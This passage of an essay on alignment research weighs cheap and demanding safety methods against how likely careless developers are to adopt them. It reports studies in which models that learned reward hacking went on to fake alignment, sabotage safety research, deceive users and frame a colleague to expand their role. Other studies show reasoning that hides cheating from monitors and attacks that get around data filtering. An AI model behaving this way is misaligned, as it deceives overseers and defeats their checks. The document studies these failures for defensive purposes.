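- It shows when it has failed.
- It survives later training by the developer or its customers.
- Outsiders can check whether the developer has used it.

Outside checks matter because customers and regulators can't reward or require a precaution that they can't see. Outsiders can check compliance with FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, since a tester needs only access to the model. Some of the properties can conflict. For example, if a method loses its effect gradually, people may not notice when it stops working.

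### Human feedback, which developers wanted anyway

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the most widely adopted alignment method so far. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. If people consistently prefer harmless answers, the model should become less harmful.

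According to Dung and Mai, RLHF spread because it makes models much easier to use and developers can add it on top of other training at moderate cost. A model that has only learned to predict text behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly. RLHF is now a default part of training for many language models.

The best-known early results came from OpenAI, where Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For a model of GPT-3's full size, the feedback training took less than 2% of the computing power used in the original training. That would fit within Shlegeris's 3%, leaving aside the cost of paying people to compare answers. Even a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to adopt the method.

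But such a company would need only the part of RLHF that makes its model more useful, and it could adopt that part without the safety goals. RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters prefer, and the developer decides whether raters should reward a refusal to help with a weapon. This may be one reason Concordia AI found large differences in how often models refused harmful biology questions, even though feedback training is common.

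RLHF can also fail without anyone noticing. It depends on raters being able to recognise good work. If they can't, the model learns to produce work that looks good, and its ratings go up, which the developer can mistake for success. This problem is likely to get worse as models take on tasks that their raters don't understand.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop users from retraining the model, but it can leave dangerous material out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats.

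The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for listed terms, such as the names of pathogens, and kept any document with fewer than two matches, which was more than 90% of them. A small language model then examined the rest and kept the harmless ones. This second stage used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model, so even a safety team with a 1% share of that power could run it. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips.

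The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons and no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge. Filtering made a bigger difference when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from papers on the filtered topics. Earlier protections that developers add after the main training had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

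Filtering also survived further training on harmless text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that teaches a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful requests. The same training left the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology unchanged, because ordinary articles contain little of the material that was filtered out. A customer who adapts a filtered model for office work is therefore unlikely to remove the protection by accident.

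The method is also fairly safe if a developer skips the second stage and deletes every document the word list catches. The model will lose more harmless biology, but it won't be more dangerous. In the strongest version of the filter, this cruder approach removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A word list with gaps would be worse, because it would leave dangerous documents in the data.

Data filtering can work by default for developers that start from somebody else's model. They inherit the protection if the company that trained the original model filtered its data, but they can't filter that data afterwards if the company didn't. A few companies that train widely used open-weight models therefore make this decision for many others, and persuading those companies might achieve more than persuading each developer who builds on their models.

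But a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it if somebody supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant passage with a question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped against this, and filtering and circuit breaking together withstood more kinds of attack than either did alone. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters more as models learn to search the web, although anyone whose model can find a document could probably have found it themselves.

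It is also unclear how much protection 10,000 steps of resistance gives in practice. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. Getting good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The biology documents used in the attack come from a project that cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. That could stop a lone attacker but not a government. The models in the study were small, and most of the tests used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology.

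Filtering training data protects against misuse much more than against loss of control. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in only a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. A developer can leave out papers about a virus, but it can't make a model loyal or honest by removing a particular set of documents.

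Outsiders can check an open-weight model by questioning it and then trying to retrain it, but with a closed model they mostly have to trust the developer. Several leading companies have said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account of what any of them removed, how they did it or how well it worked.

### Giving a model permission to cheat

Careless developers are likely to give their models badly designed tasks. In a typical coding task, a program tests the model's code and rewards the model if the code passes. If the model can pass by ending the program before any test runs, it may learn to do that instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

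MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that this habit can lead to much worse behaviour. They taught a model about such tricks, then trained it on Anthropic's real coding tasks where the tricks were possible. The model learned to cheat, and in unrelated tests it also pretended to share its developer's goals, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious people. This spread from one narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

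A careless developer won't search thousands of tasks for loopholes and repair them, though that is the obvious solution. Anthropic also tried a remedy that takes much less work, *inoculation prompting*, which adds a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it is no longer disobeying anyone, so it is less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used the remedy in training its production models.

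Few alignment methods could be easier to use than inoculation prompting, which needs no extra computing power and little work beyond editing a prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in four experiments with small open models, using training examples that taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. In one experiment, they trained a model entirely on code that cheated. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. The prompts also did little harm when the examples contained no bad habit, although one model became worse at following instructions. A developer could therefore use the method widely without first finding out which data is faulty.

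*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the main finding outside Anthropic. It trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive users, help with harmful requests and act against people who threatened its interests. When the training prompt said that cheating counted as "aligned behavior in this case", the model cheated just as much but scored about as well on evaluations of these other behaviors as models that had never learned to cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compared inoculation prompting with penalties for detected cheating in a much smaller model. The best interventions kept performance close to that of a model trained on tasks without loopholes.

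It is less certain how often a careless developer would need the remedy. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at AISI. Nearly all of them learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. The most misaligned of these runs had overall misalignment rates of only 4% to 6%. In other runs, the models learned the tricks from documents instead, and one of them framed a human colleague in 65% of trials of a scenario where doing so would expand its own role.

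Golechha and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting and found no measurable benefit, according to Jose and Stastny. This is weak evidence against the method, because there was little misbehaviour to prevent. A commenter on Golechha and colleagues' post accepts that the low rates of misbehaviour and wide margins of error make it hard to say much about that part of the work.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broader misbehaviour when they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide variety of tasks that allowed cheating, without first teaching the models about the tricks. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so on new kinds of tasks. In a further experiment, the prompt said that cheating was completely unacceptable, which should have made misalignment more likely, but it didn't produce any.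 One possible explanation is that the models learned many separate tricks instead of coming to see themselves as cheats. A developer who skips the remedy might therefore be lucky, but the remedy takes only one sentence, so it can be worth using even if the danger seldom arises.

A careless developer can easily get the remedy wrong. Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop a small model from learning to agree with mistaken users. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as a training prompt, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Developers can improve their odds by testing prompts before training and choosing the one that makes the model misbehave most. Across four tests, the correlation between how much a prompt made the model misbehave and how well it later worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The check takes little effort, but a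 rushed developer may not bother, and the check failed completely with a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

Ordinary tests may also miss a failure. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten resulting models said their name was Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without the prompt. When tested with the prompt, they did so almost every time. Some models gave his name when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

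Other simple repairs have the same problem. Mixing a few bad examples with many good ones can still leave a model misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. The model almost never gave a misaligned answer to standard questions, but it did so 22% of the time when told to format its answer as a Python program. Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time in the Python format, which was still ten times as often as on the standard questions.

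Inoculation prompting may leave fewer hidden faults in reinforcement learning, where developers need it most. In this kind of training, a model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with GPT-4.1, the exact training prompt triggered misaligned answers 12% of the time, compared with 22% when the model had learned from another model's answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer triggered any. But learning from its own answers didn't reliably help every model they tried.

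A leading developer might also try to inoculate a model before publishing it, so that the model would stay safe even if a careless follower later trained it on bad tasks. This would be ideal for the least careful developer, who wouldn't have to know anything about the problem. Jose and Stastny tested the idea by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents, such as news articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The training seemed to instil this view, since the model's answers praised reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of the model's own cheating.

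The model then learned to cheat and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined measure where higher is worse, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The documents seem to have changed what the model said about cheating without breaking the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny used only one model and far less text than a large developer could, so the approach may still work on a larger scale. But a leader that hopes to protect followers in this way could be misled by interviews with the model, which in this case would have suggested that the treatment had worked.

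Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer used inoculation prompting, since the line that permits cheating appears only in the training prompts. The method also doesn't necessarily stop the cheating itself, so a model trained this way might still do something like the attack on Hugging Face.

### When a method depends on restraint

Monitors like OpenAI's, which read a model's written reasoning, are fairly cheap to run. But the reasoning remains useful only if developers don't punish the model for what it writes in it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a model punished this way can learn to keep cheating without mentioning it (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

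This is an easy mistake for a careless developer to make. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and no company wants to see that in its product. Penalizing such statements could make them disappear. The developer would then see cleaner reasoning and fewer alarms, and might conclude that the model had improved, when in fact the penalty had disabled the monitor.

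A developer can make a model's written reasoning misleading by accident. Golechha and colleagues sometimes trained with a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With a high penalty, one model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, even though nobody had punished it for admitting that it cheated. Models also differ in how much they reveal, and Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi K2.5 write explicitly that it was going to cheat.

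Cryptographers have dealt with a similar dependence on good behaviour. AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, requires programmers to supply a different number for every message they encrypt with the same key. If a programmer reuses a number by mistake, an eavesdropper can learn how the two messages differ and work out enough to forge new ones. For years, the main protection was to tell programmers not to reuse numbers.

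RFC 8452, a specification from 2019, describes a version that limits the damage. This version calculates a kind of fingerprint from the whole message and the number, and uses it as the starting point for the encryption. Two different messages therefore get different starting points even if the programmer has used the same number for both. An eavesdropper can tell whether the two messages were identical but learns little else. Frequent reuse still weakens the protection, but a single mistake is no longer disastrous. Encryption is somewhat slower because the program has to go through each message twice.

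Alignment researchers could likewise design methods on the assumption that somebody will break the rules. To protect readable reasoning, the training software could remove the reasoning before grading an answer, as Dubiński and colleagues say MacDiarmid and colleagues' system did, so that the grade can't directly penalize it. If popular training software did this by default, a careless developer would have to change the default to make the usual mistake of grading the reasoning. The developer would still risk an accident like the one at AISI, where the reasoning became misleading although nobody had graded its content.

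## Which developers should set the priorities of alignment research?

An alignment method that still works when used carelessly may help a careful developer less than one that requires skill and patience. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much risk each developer poses, whether it would adopt the method, and how well the method would work when that developer used it.

### Two methods compared

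To estimate how much risk a method removes, multiply three numbers for each developer and add up the results:

risk removed = sum of (effective risk × chance of adoption × share of risk removed)

The last number is the share the method removes when the developer carries it out, which may be much smaller than the share it removes in a laboratory.

Suppose again, using invented figures, that the leader's risk is 5% and the follower's is 20% × q, where q is the chance that the follower ever becomes able to cause a catastrophe. A research team can build a demanding method or a tolerant one.

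| | Demanding method | Tolerant method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the leader adopts it | 90% | 95% |
| Share of the leader's risk removed | 60% | 25% |
| Chance that the follower adopts it | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the follower's risk removed | 20% | 20% |
| Percentage points removed at the leader | 2.7 | 1.19 |
| Percentage points removed at the follower | 0.2q | 2.4q |

The demanding method removes 2.7 + 0.2q points in total, and the tolerant one removes about 1.19 + 2.4q. The tolerant method is therefore better if q is above about 0.69. With ten such followers, the threshold falls to about 0.07.

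These figures assume that the leader has time to apply the demanding method properly. If haste cuts the method's effect at the leader from 60% to 20%, the method removes only 0.9 + 0.2q points, which is less than the tolerant method removes at any value of q. A rushed leader is therefore a reason to design methods that tolerate carelessness, even if all the risk lies at the frontier.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a demanding method that rushing could easily undermine. The company audits a model several times during training, using many techniques in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, staff look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. If each round removed a quarter of the remaining risk, three rounds would remove 58% of the original risk and one round would remove 25%. In the example, a leading developer with time for only one round would do slightly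 better with the tolerant method even if q were zero.

Small changes at the follower can also reverse the result. Suppose the leader isn't rushed, the follower's chance of adopting the demanding method rises from 5% to 15%, and that method removes 30% of the follower's risk instead of 20%. The demanding method is then slightly better at every value of q. A team might therefore do the most good by taking a demanding method that already works and making it easier to use, for example by automating the audits.

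### Solving the leaders' problems first

Some safety plans assume that a responsible company is in the lead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is written for an imaginary developer called Magma. Until AI makes AI software research more than three times as fast, Magma should increase its models' capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on warning others about the risks, tightening security and getting ready to use AI for safety research.

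A similar plan supplements *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the plan assumes that a responsible developer leads by 1 to 12 months. The developer keeps scaling until its AI systems are capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy enough to do that work.

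This approach is attractive because the leader's AI might then find an alignment method that everyone can use. If the method takes few resources to use, competitors will adopt it. If it still takes many, competitors who are racing hard won't, and the leader has to stay ahead of them, sabotage them or persuade governments to restrain them. So the plan addresses the leader's problems first, but a peaceful outcome still depends on what careless developers are willing to adopt.

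The roadmap also considers having the leading developer let a competitor overtake it. The leader would stop increasing its models' capabilities, put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever went ahead. One objection is that competitors might fail to apply the results correctly, although the roadmap warns that a company wanting to stay in front would find this argument convenient.

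The plan itself describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably its most likely outcome, and predicts that companies will do something much less reasonable in practice. The lead it assumes may also be too long, since OpenAI followed Anthropic within the month on AISI's simulated network attack in April 2026.

Plans for a single careful company can also fail at many points. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan and argues that the plan fails if any of them fails. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. But some of the conditions have built-in alternatives, and a plan with several ways to succeed at each step is much more likely to work than this calculation suggests.

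### Why cheap methods may fail together

The main technical reason for starting with the leaders is that methods cheap enough for everybody may stop working on the most capable systems. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. One condition is that developers can't or won't pay the safety tax. The other six are:

- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
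- models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- something sets off emergent misalignment;
- judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it;
- models apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Method | How it works | Does unwillingness to pay defeat it? | How many of the other six defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
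| RLHF | People rate the model's answers | No | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by written principles | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | No | 2 |
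| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Yes | 1 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |

The counts come from Dung and Mai's summary table, which their text sometimes contradicts. In the text, they add deception and collusion to the weaknesses of iterated amplification, for a total of three, and count extreme capability as a definite weakness of Scientist AI.

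A developer that is unwilling to pay for alignment rules out only the two costly methods, but those have the fewest other weaknesses. Most of the remaining methods fail in the same circumstances. If the developer used RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training together, all three could still fail at once, for instance when its model becomes too capable for anyone to judge its work.

This possibility matters a great deal when comparing the two methods. If there is a one in five chance that some such condition makes the tolerant method useless but leaves the demanding one intact, the demanding method is better at every value of q in the case of an unhurried leader and a single follower.

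Representation engineering seems to be an exception, since it needs few resources and has only two of the six weaknesses. But the list of conditions leaves out bad execution and deliberate removal, which are the most likely problems at a careless developer. Harmless further training quickly undid circuit breaking, which is a representation engineering method.

Counting weaknesses also ignores how likely each one is. A reckless developer will almost certainly refuse to pay for an expensive method, while nobody knows whether AI systems will collude or capabilities will jump. For that developer, a cheap method with six uncertain weaknesses may be safer than an expensive one it will never use. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on theoretical argument rather than tests comparing the methods.

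They draw three lessons for research. Public projects should develop the expensive methods, because these projects face less competitive pressure than companies do. Frontier companies should try combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only problem in the table that defeats both. The combination might eventually suit followers too, but nobody has yet shown that debate works when used to train a leading language model. Researchers should also study how models generalise from alignment training, because dangerous generalisation can defeat every method in the table except Scientist AI.

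### Methods that developers want to use

Gleave wants every dangerously capable model to be safe, not just the most advanced ones, and thinks researchers should aim for methods so good that every developer wants them. No law requires RLHF, for example, but a developer that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage. Researchers can also help by turning scattered techniques into standard practices and by finding out which safety problems are expensive to solve.

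He also thinks public comparisons of models could help. Many customers would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about having finished a task, but they can't tell which models lie. If they could, honesty would help a company sell its model. The same pressure is unlikely to work for faults that customers never see, such as a tendency to misbehave only when the stakes are very high.

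Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) argue in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that AI companies already have strong incentives to develop anything that makes their models more useful, so a government or charity that funds such work may only be paying for what the companies would have done anyway. This gives outside funders a reason to be wary of Gleave's approach. Guest and colleagues want public money to go to the work that most reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it improves the product.

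By that standard, a method that every developer wants may be a poor choice for a charity to fund, even if it is very useful. Some of these methods may still be worth funding, because a method can be profitable to use but not worth inventing for any one company if all its rivals can copy it. Leading companies also have reasons to work on the problems of their most advanced models. They have much less reason to make a follower's model safer, so outsiders who do this are less likely to duplicate someone else's work.

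*Ten people on the inside* expects many more people who worry about catastrophe to work outside a careless company than inside it. It recommends planning for research that outsiders can hand over to the company's ten concerned employees, who would then need only enough time and computing power to apply a finished method.

Some safety specialists would concentrate instead on the organisations that use AI. A bank or a hospital decides what data a model can read, what it may do without asking and who watches it, and the developer can't make all these decisions in advance. Similarly, airlines run their own safety departments even though other companies build the aircraft. OpenAI's estimate of how much ChatGPT's software and instructions restrain a model also suggests that the setting matters.

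Such work can keep a protection in place after the developer hands over the model, but it can't stop an attacker, because the attacker is the user and wants the protection gone. It also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests. For reducing catastrophic risk, it is a useful addition to work on the models themselves but a weak substitute for it.

### Developers that would adopt nothing

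The most reckless developers may refuse a safety method however easy it is to adopt. If the follower in the example adopts neither method, the tolerant method removes only 1.19 points and the demanding one removes 2.7, so the team should design for the leader. Tolerant methods are useful for developers that are careless but persuadable, like the company with ten worried employees.

The others have to be restrained. With q at 0.8, either method removes about 3 points of risk, while a law that halved q would remove 8. Guest and colleagues suggest several ways to keep dangerous systems from reckless or malicious developers:

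- require a licence to develop or release a risky model;
- block malicious developers' access to large clusters of chips;
- protect the leaders' models from theft;
- limit the publication of the most powerful models' weights.

Such a law would have to apply in every country where a dangerous developer could work, and a research team has much less power to bring that about than to finish a technical project. The 8 points are a reason to support regulation, but they don't measure what one team could achieve by campaigning for it.

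Regulation can also change which method researchers should build. In the example, either method removes 20% of the follower's risk if the follower uses it, so the tolerant method's only advantage is that the follower is more likely to adopt it. If a law made both developers adopt whichever method the team built, the demanding method would remove 3 + 4q points and the tolerant one 1.25 + 4q, so the demanding method would be better at every value of q.

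That assumes the follower makes the same effort when compelled. If it did the minimum and the demanding method removed only 5% of its risk, the tolerant method would again be better once q passed about 0.58. A regulator that can check only whether a company owns safety software should prefer a method that works even when the company uses it grudgingly.

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, the most ambitious kind of regulation. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI so that each could take its time without fearing that the other would cut corners. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alignment methods that are demanding to use would be much more valuable in that world, because the leaders would have years to apply them and fewer careless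 developers would be free to continue.

The roadmap discussed above is for Plan C, in which a responsible company leads but has no such deal. In Plan D, the leading company keeps training more capable systems and its safety team can't stop it. The research team's choice therefore depends partly on a political forecast. It can design for patient developers if it expects Plan A, but it should design for rushed ones, even at the frontier, if it expects Plan D.

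Yudkowsky and Soares think that no available method would be enough for superhuman AI, so the whole world must stop trying to build it. If they are right, the share of risk removed in the formula would be close to zero for both methods and both developers, and choosing between them would hardly matter. Technical work could still help by producing evidence that alignment is out of reach. Under its plan for repeated audits, Anthropic would explain why alignment looks intractable if it kept failing in the same way. But a company in a race would have a strong incentive to avoid that conclusion, and outsiders would need access to the failed attempts to judge it.

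### When a safety method gives false assurance

A method that is easy to adopt may make people feel safer than they are. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* favours simple plans that developers could realistically use, but acknowledges that they might become an excuse for developing AI at full speed. That would be disastrous if the plans didn't work well enough. The post argues that the risk is worth taking because the plans seem like the best practical hope.

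Guest and colleagues describe how false assurance can arise. A method may make a system look aligned without making it so. In one early experiment, researchers rewarded a robot for grasping objects, and it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so it only seemed to be holding the object. A method may also work on today's models and fail on later ones, after people have come to trust it. And a company may do safety work mainly for its reputation.

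Guest and colleagues' example of the second problem is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of this with RLHF. They suggest that this failure may have been good for the world, because the episode did little harm and made more people aware of the alignment problem. RLHF might have hidden the problem without solving it for more capable systems.

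Researchers should still address small failures. The failures of summer 2026 were also informative, but they involved real break-ins, and a later one could do much more damage. The methods researchers develop should leave evidence when they fail. Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to test important systems, and researchers to state whether they expect a method to keep working as models improve. They also want developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a model after release.

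A careless developer is the least likely to read such a warning or invite an auditor. So researchers may need to build the warning into a tolerant method's software, which would stop or display the warning when someone uses it on a model more capable than those the researchers tested.

### Can safety work increase the risk?

Even a method that works as intended could do harm by making a dangerous release more attractive. Suppose releasing a model is worth 1 unit to its developer and 2 to society, and a catastrophe would cost the developer 10 and society 100. A self-interested developer will release the model if the risk is below 10%, but the release benefits society only if the risk is below 2%. Guest and colleagues call the range between 2% and 10% a "dangerous valley".

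If the model starts with a 12% risk, the developer holds it back. A method that removes a fifth of the risk brings it down to 9.6%, and the developer releases the model. Society then faces a 9.6% risk that it would have avoided without the method. Removing 60% of the risk would also lead to a release, at a risk of 4.8%, which is still too high for society.

This problem arises only if the developer would otherwise have withheld the model. A developer that would release it at 12% anyway becomes safer with either method. The dangerous valley therefore matters more for methods aimed at leaders. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal tests, and a method that only just got it through those tests could have increased the risk to the public. Licensing would help because a regulator could apply society's limit of 2% instead of the developer's 10%.

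A better-aligned system is a better weapon for a malicious developer. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem". A team that publishes an alignment method easy enough for anyone to use can't choose who benefits from it.

Alignment research can also contribute directly to capabilities. Guest and colleagues cite a group working on letting models handle longer texts, which said that research into models' inner workings had made its progress possible. They expect such accidental contributions to be fairly small, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

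Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make the most sweeping objection. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, so giving it to her would be wrong. AI safety would be wrong for the same reason if AI will eventually fail (meaning that it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths), a more powerful system can be expected to do more damage when it fails, and safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.

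Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. The first is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every precaution depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision while destruction requires none. The second is to limit the damage a failure does, but they argue that measures for doing this have the same weaknesses and may also delay the first failure. The third kind looks beyond the first failure, for instance to the lessons it might teach. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety measures are a mistake before the first failure, they are also a mistake before every later one.

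The last answer is doubtful because an industry that has an accident still has its models, unlike a climber, who starts again from the ground after a fall. To see why this matters, suppose there are five generations of AI, each equally likely to fail, and the damage from a failure doubles with each generation, from 1 unit to 16.

| Chance that each generation fails | Expected damage if development ends at the first failure | Expected damage if development continues |
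|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If the first failure ends development, mediocre safety is worse than poor safety, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict, but good safety is better than both. Their argument is stronger over ten generations, where the expected damage is about 34 units with a 5% chance of failure per generation and only 5 units with a 50% chance, because careful developers survive long enough to build something far more destructive.

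If development continues after a failure, every improvement in safety reduces the expected damage, however many generations there are. After the failures of 2026, which were far too small to count under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, the companies paused and then resumed. OpenAI restarted its largest training run within weeks. A disaster that killed 10,000 people might well lead governments to stop the leaders for good, but it seems less likely that every reckless follower would stop too. Withholding a safety method from a developer that would carry on regardless only adds to the number of failures.
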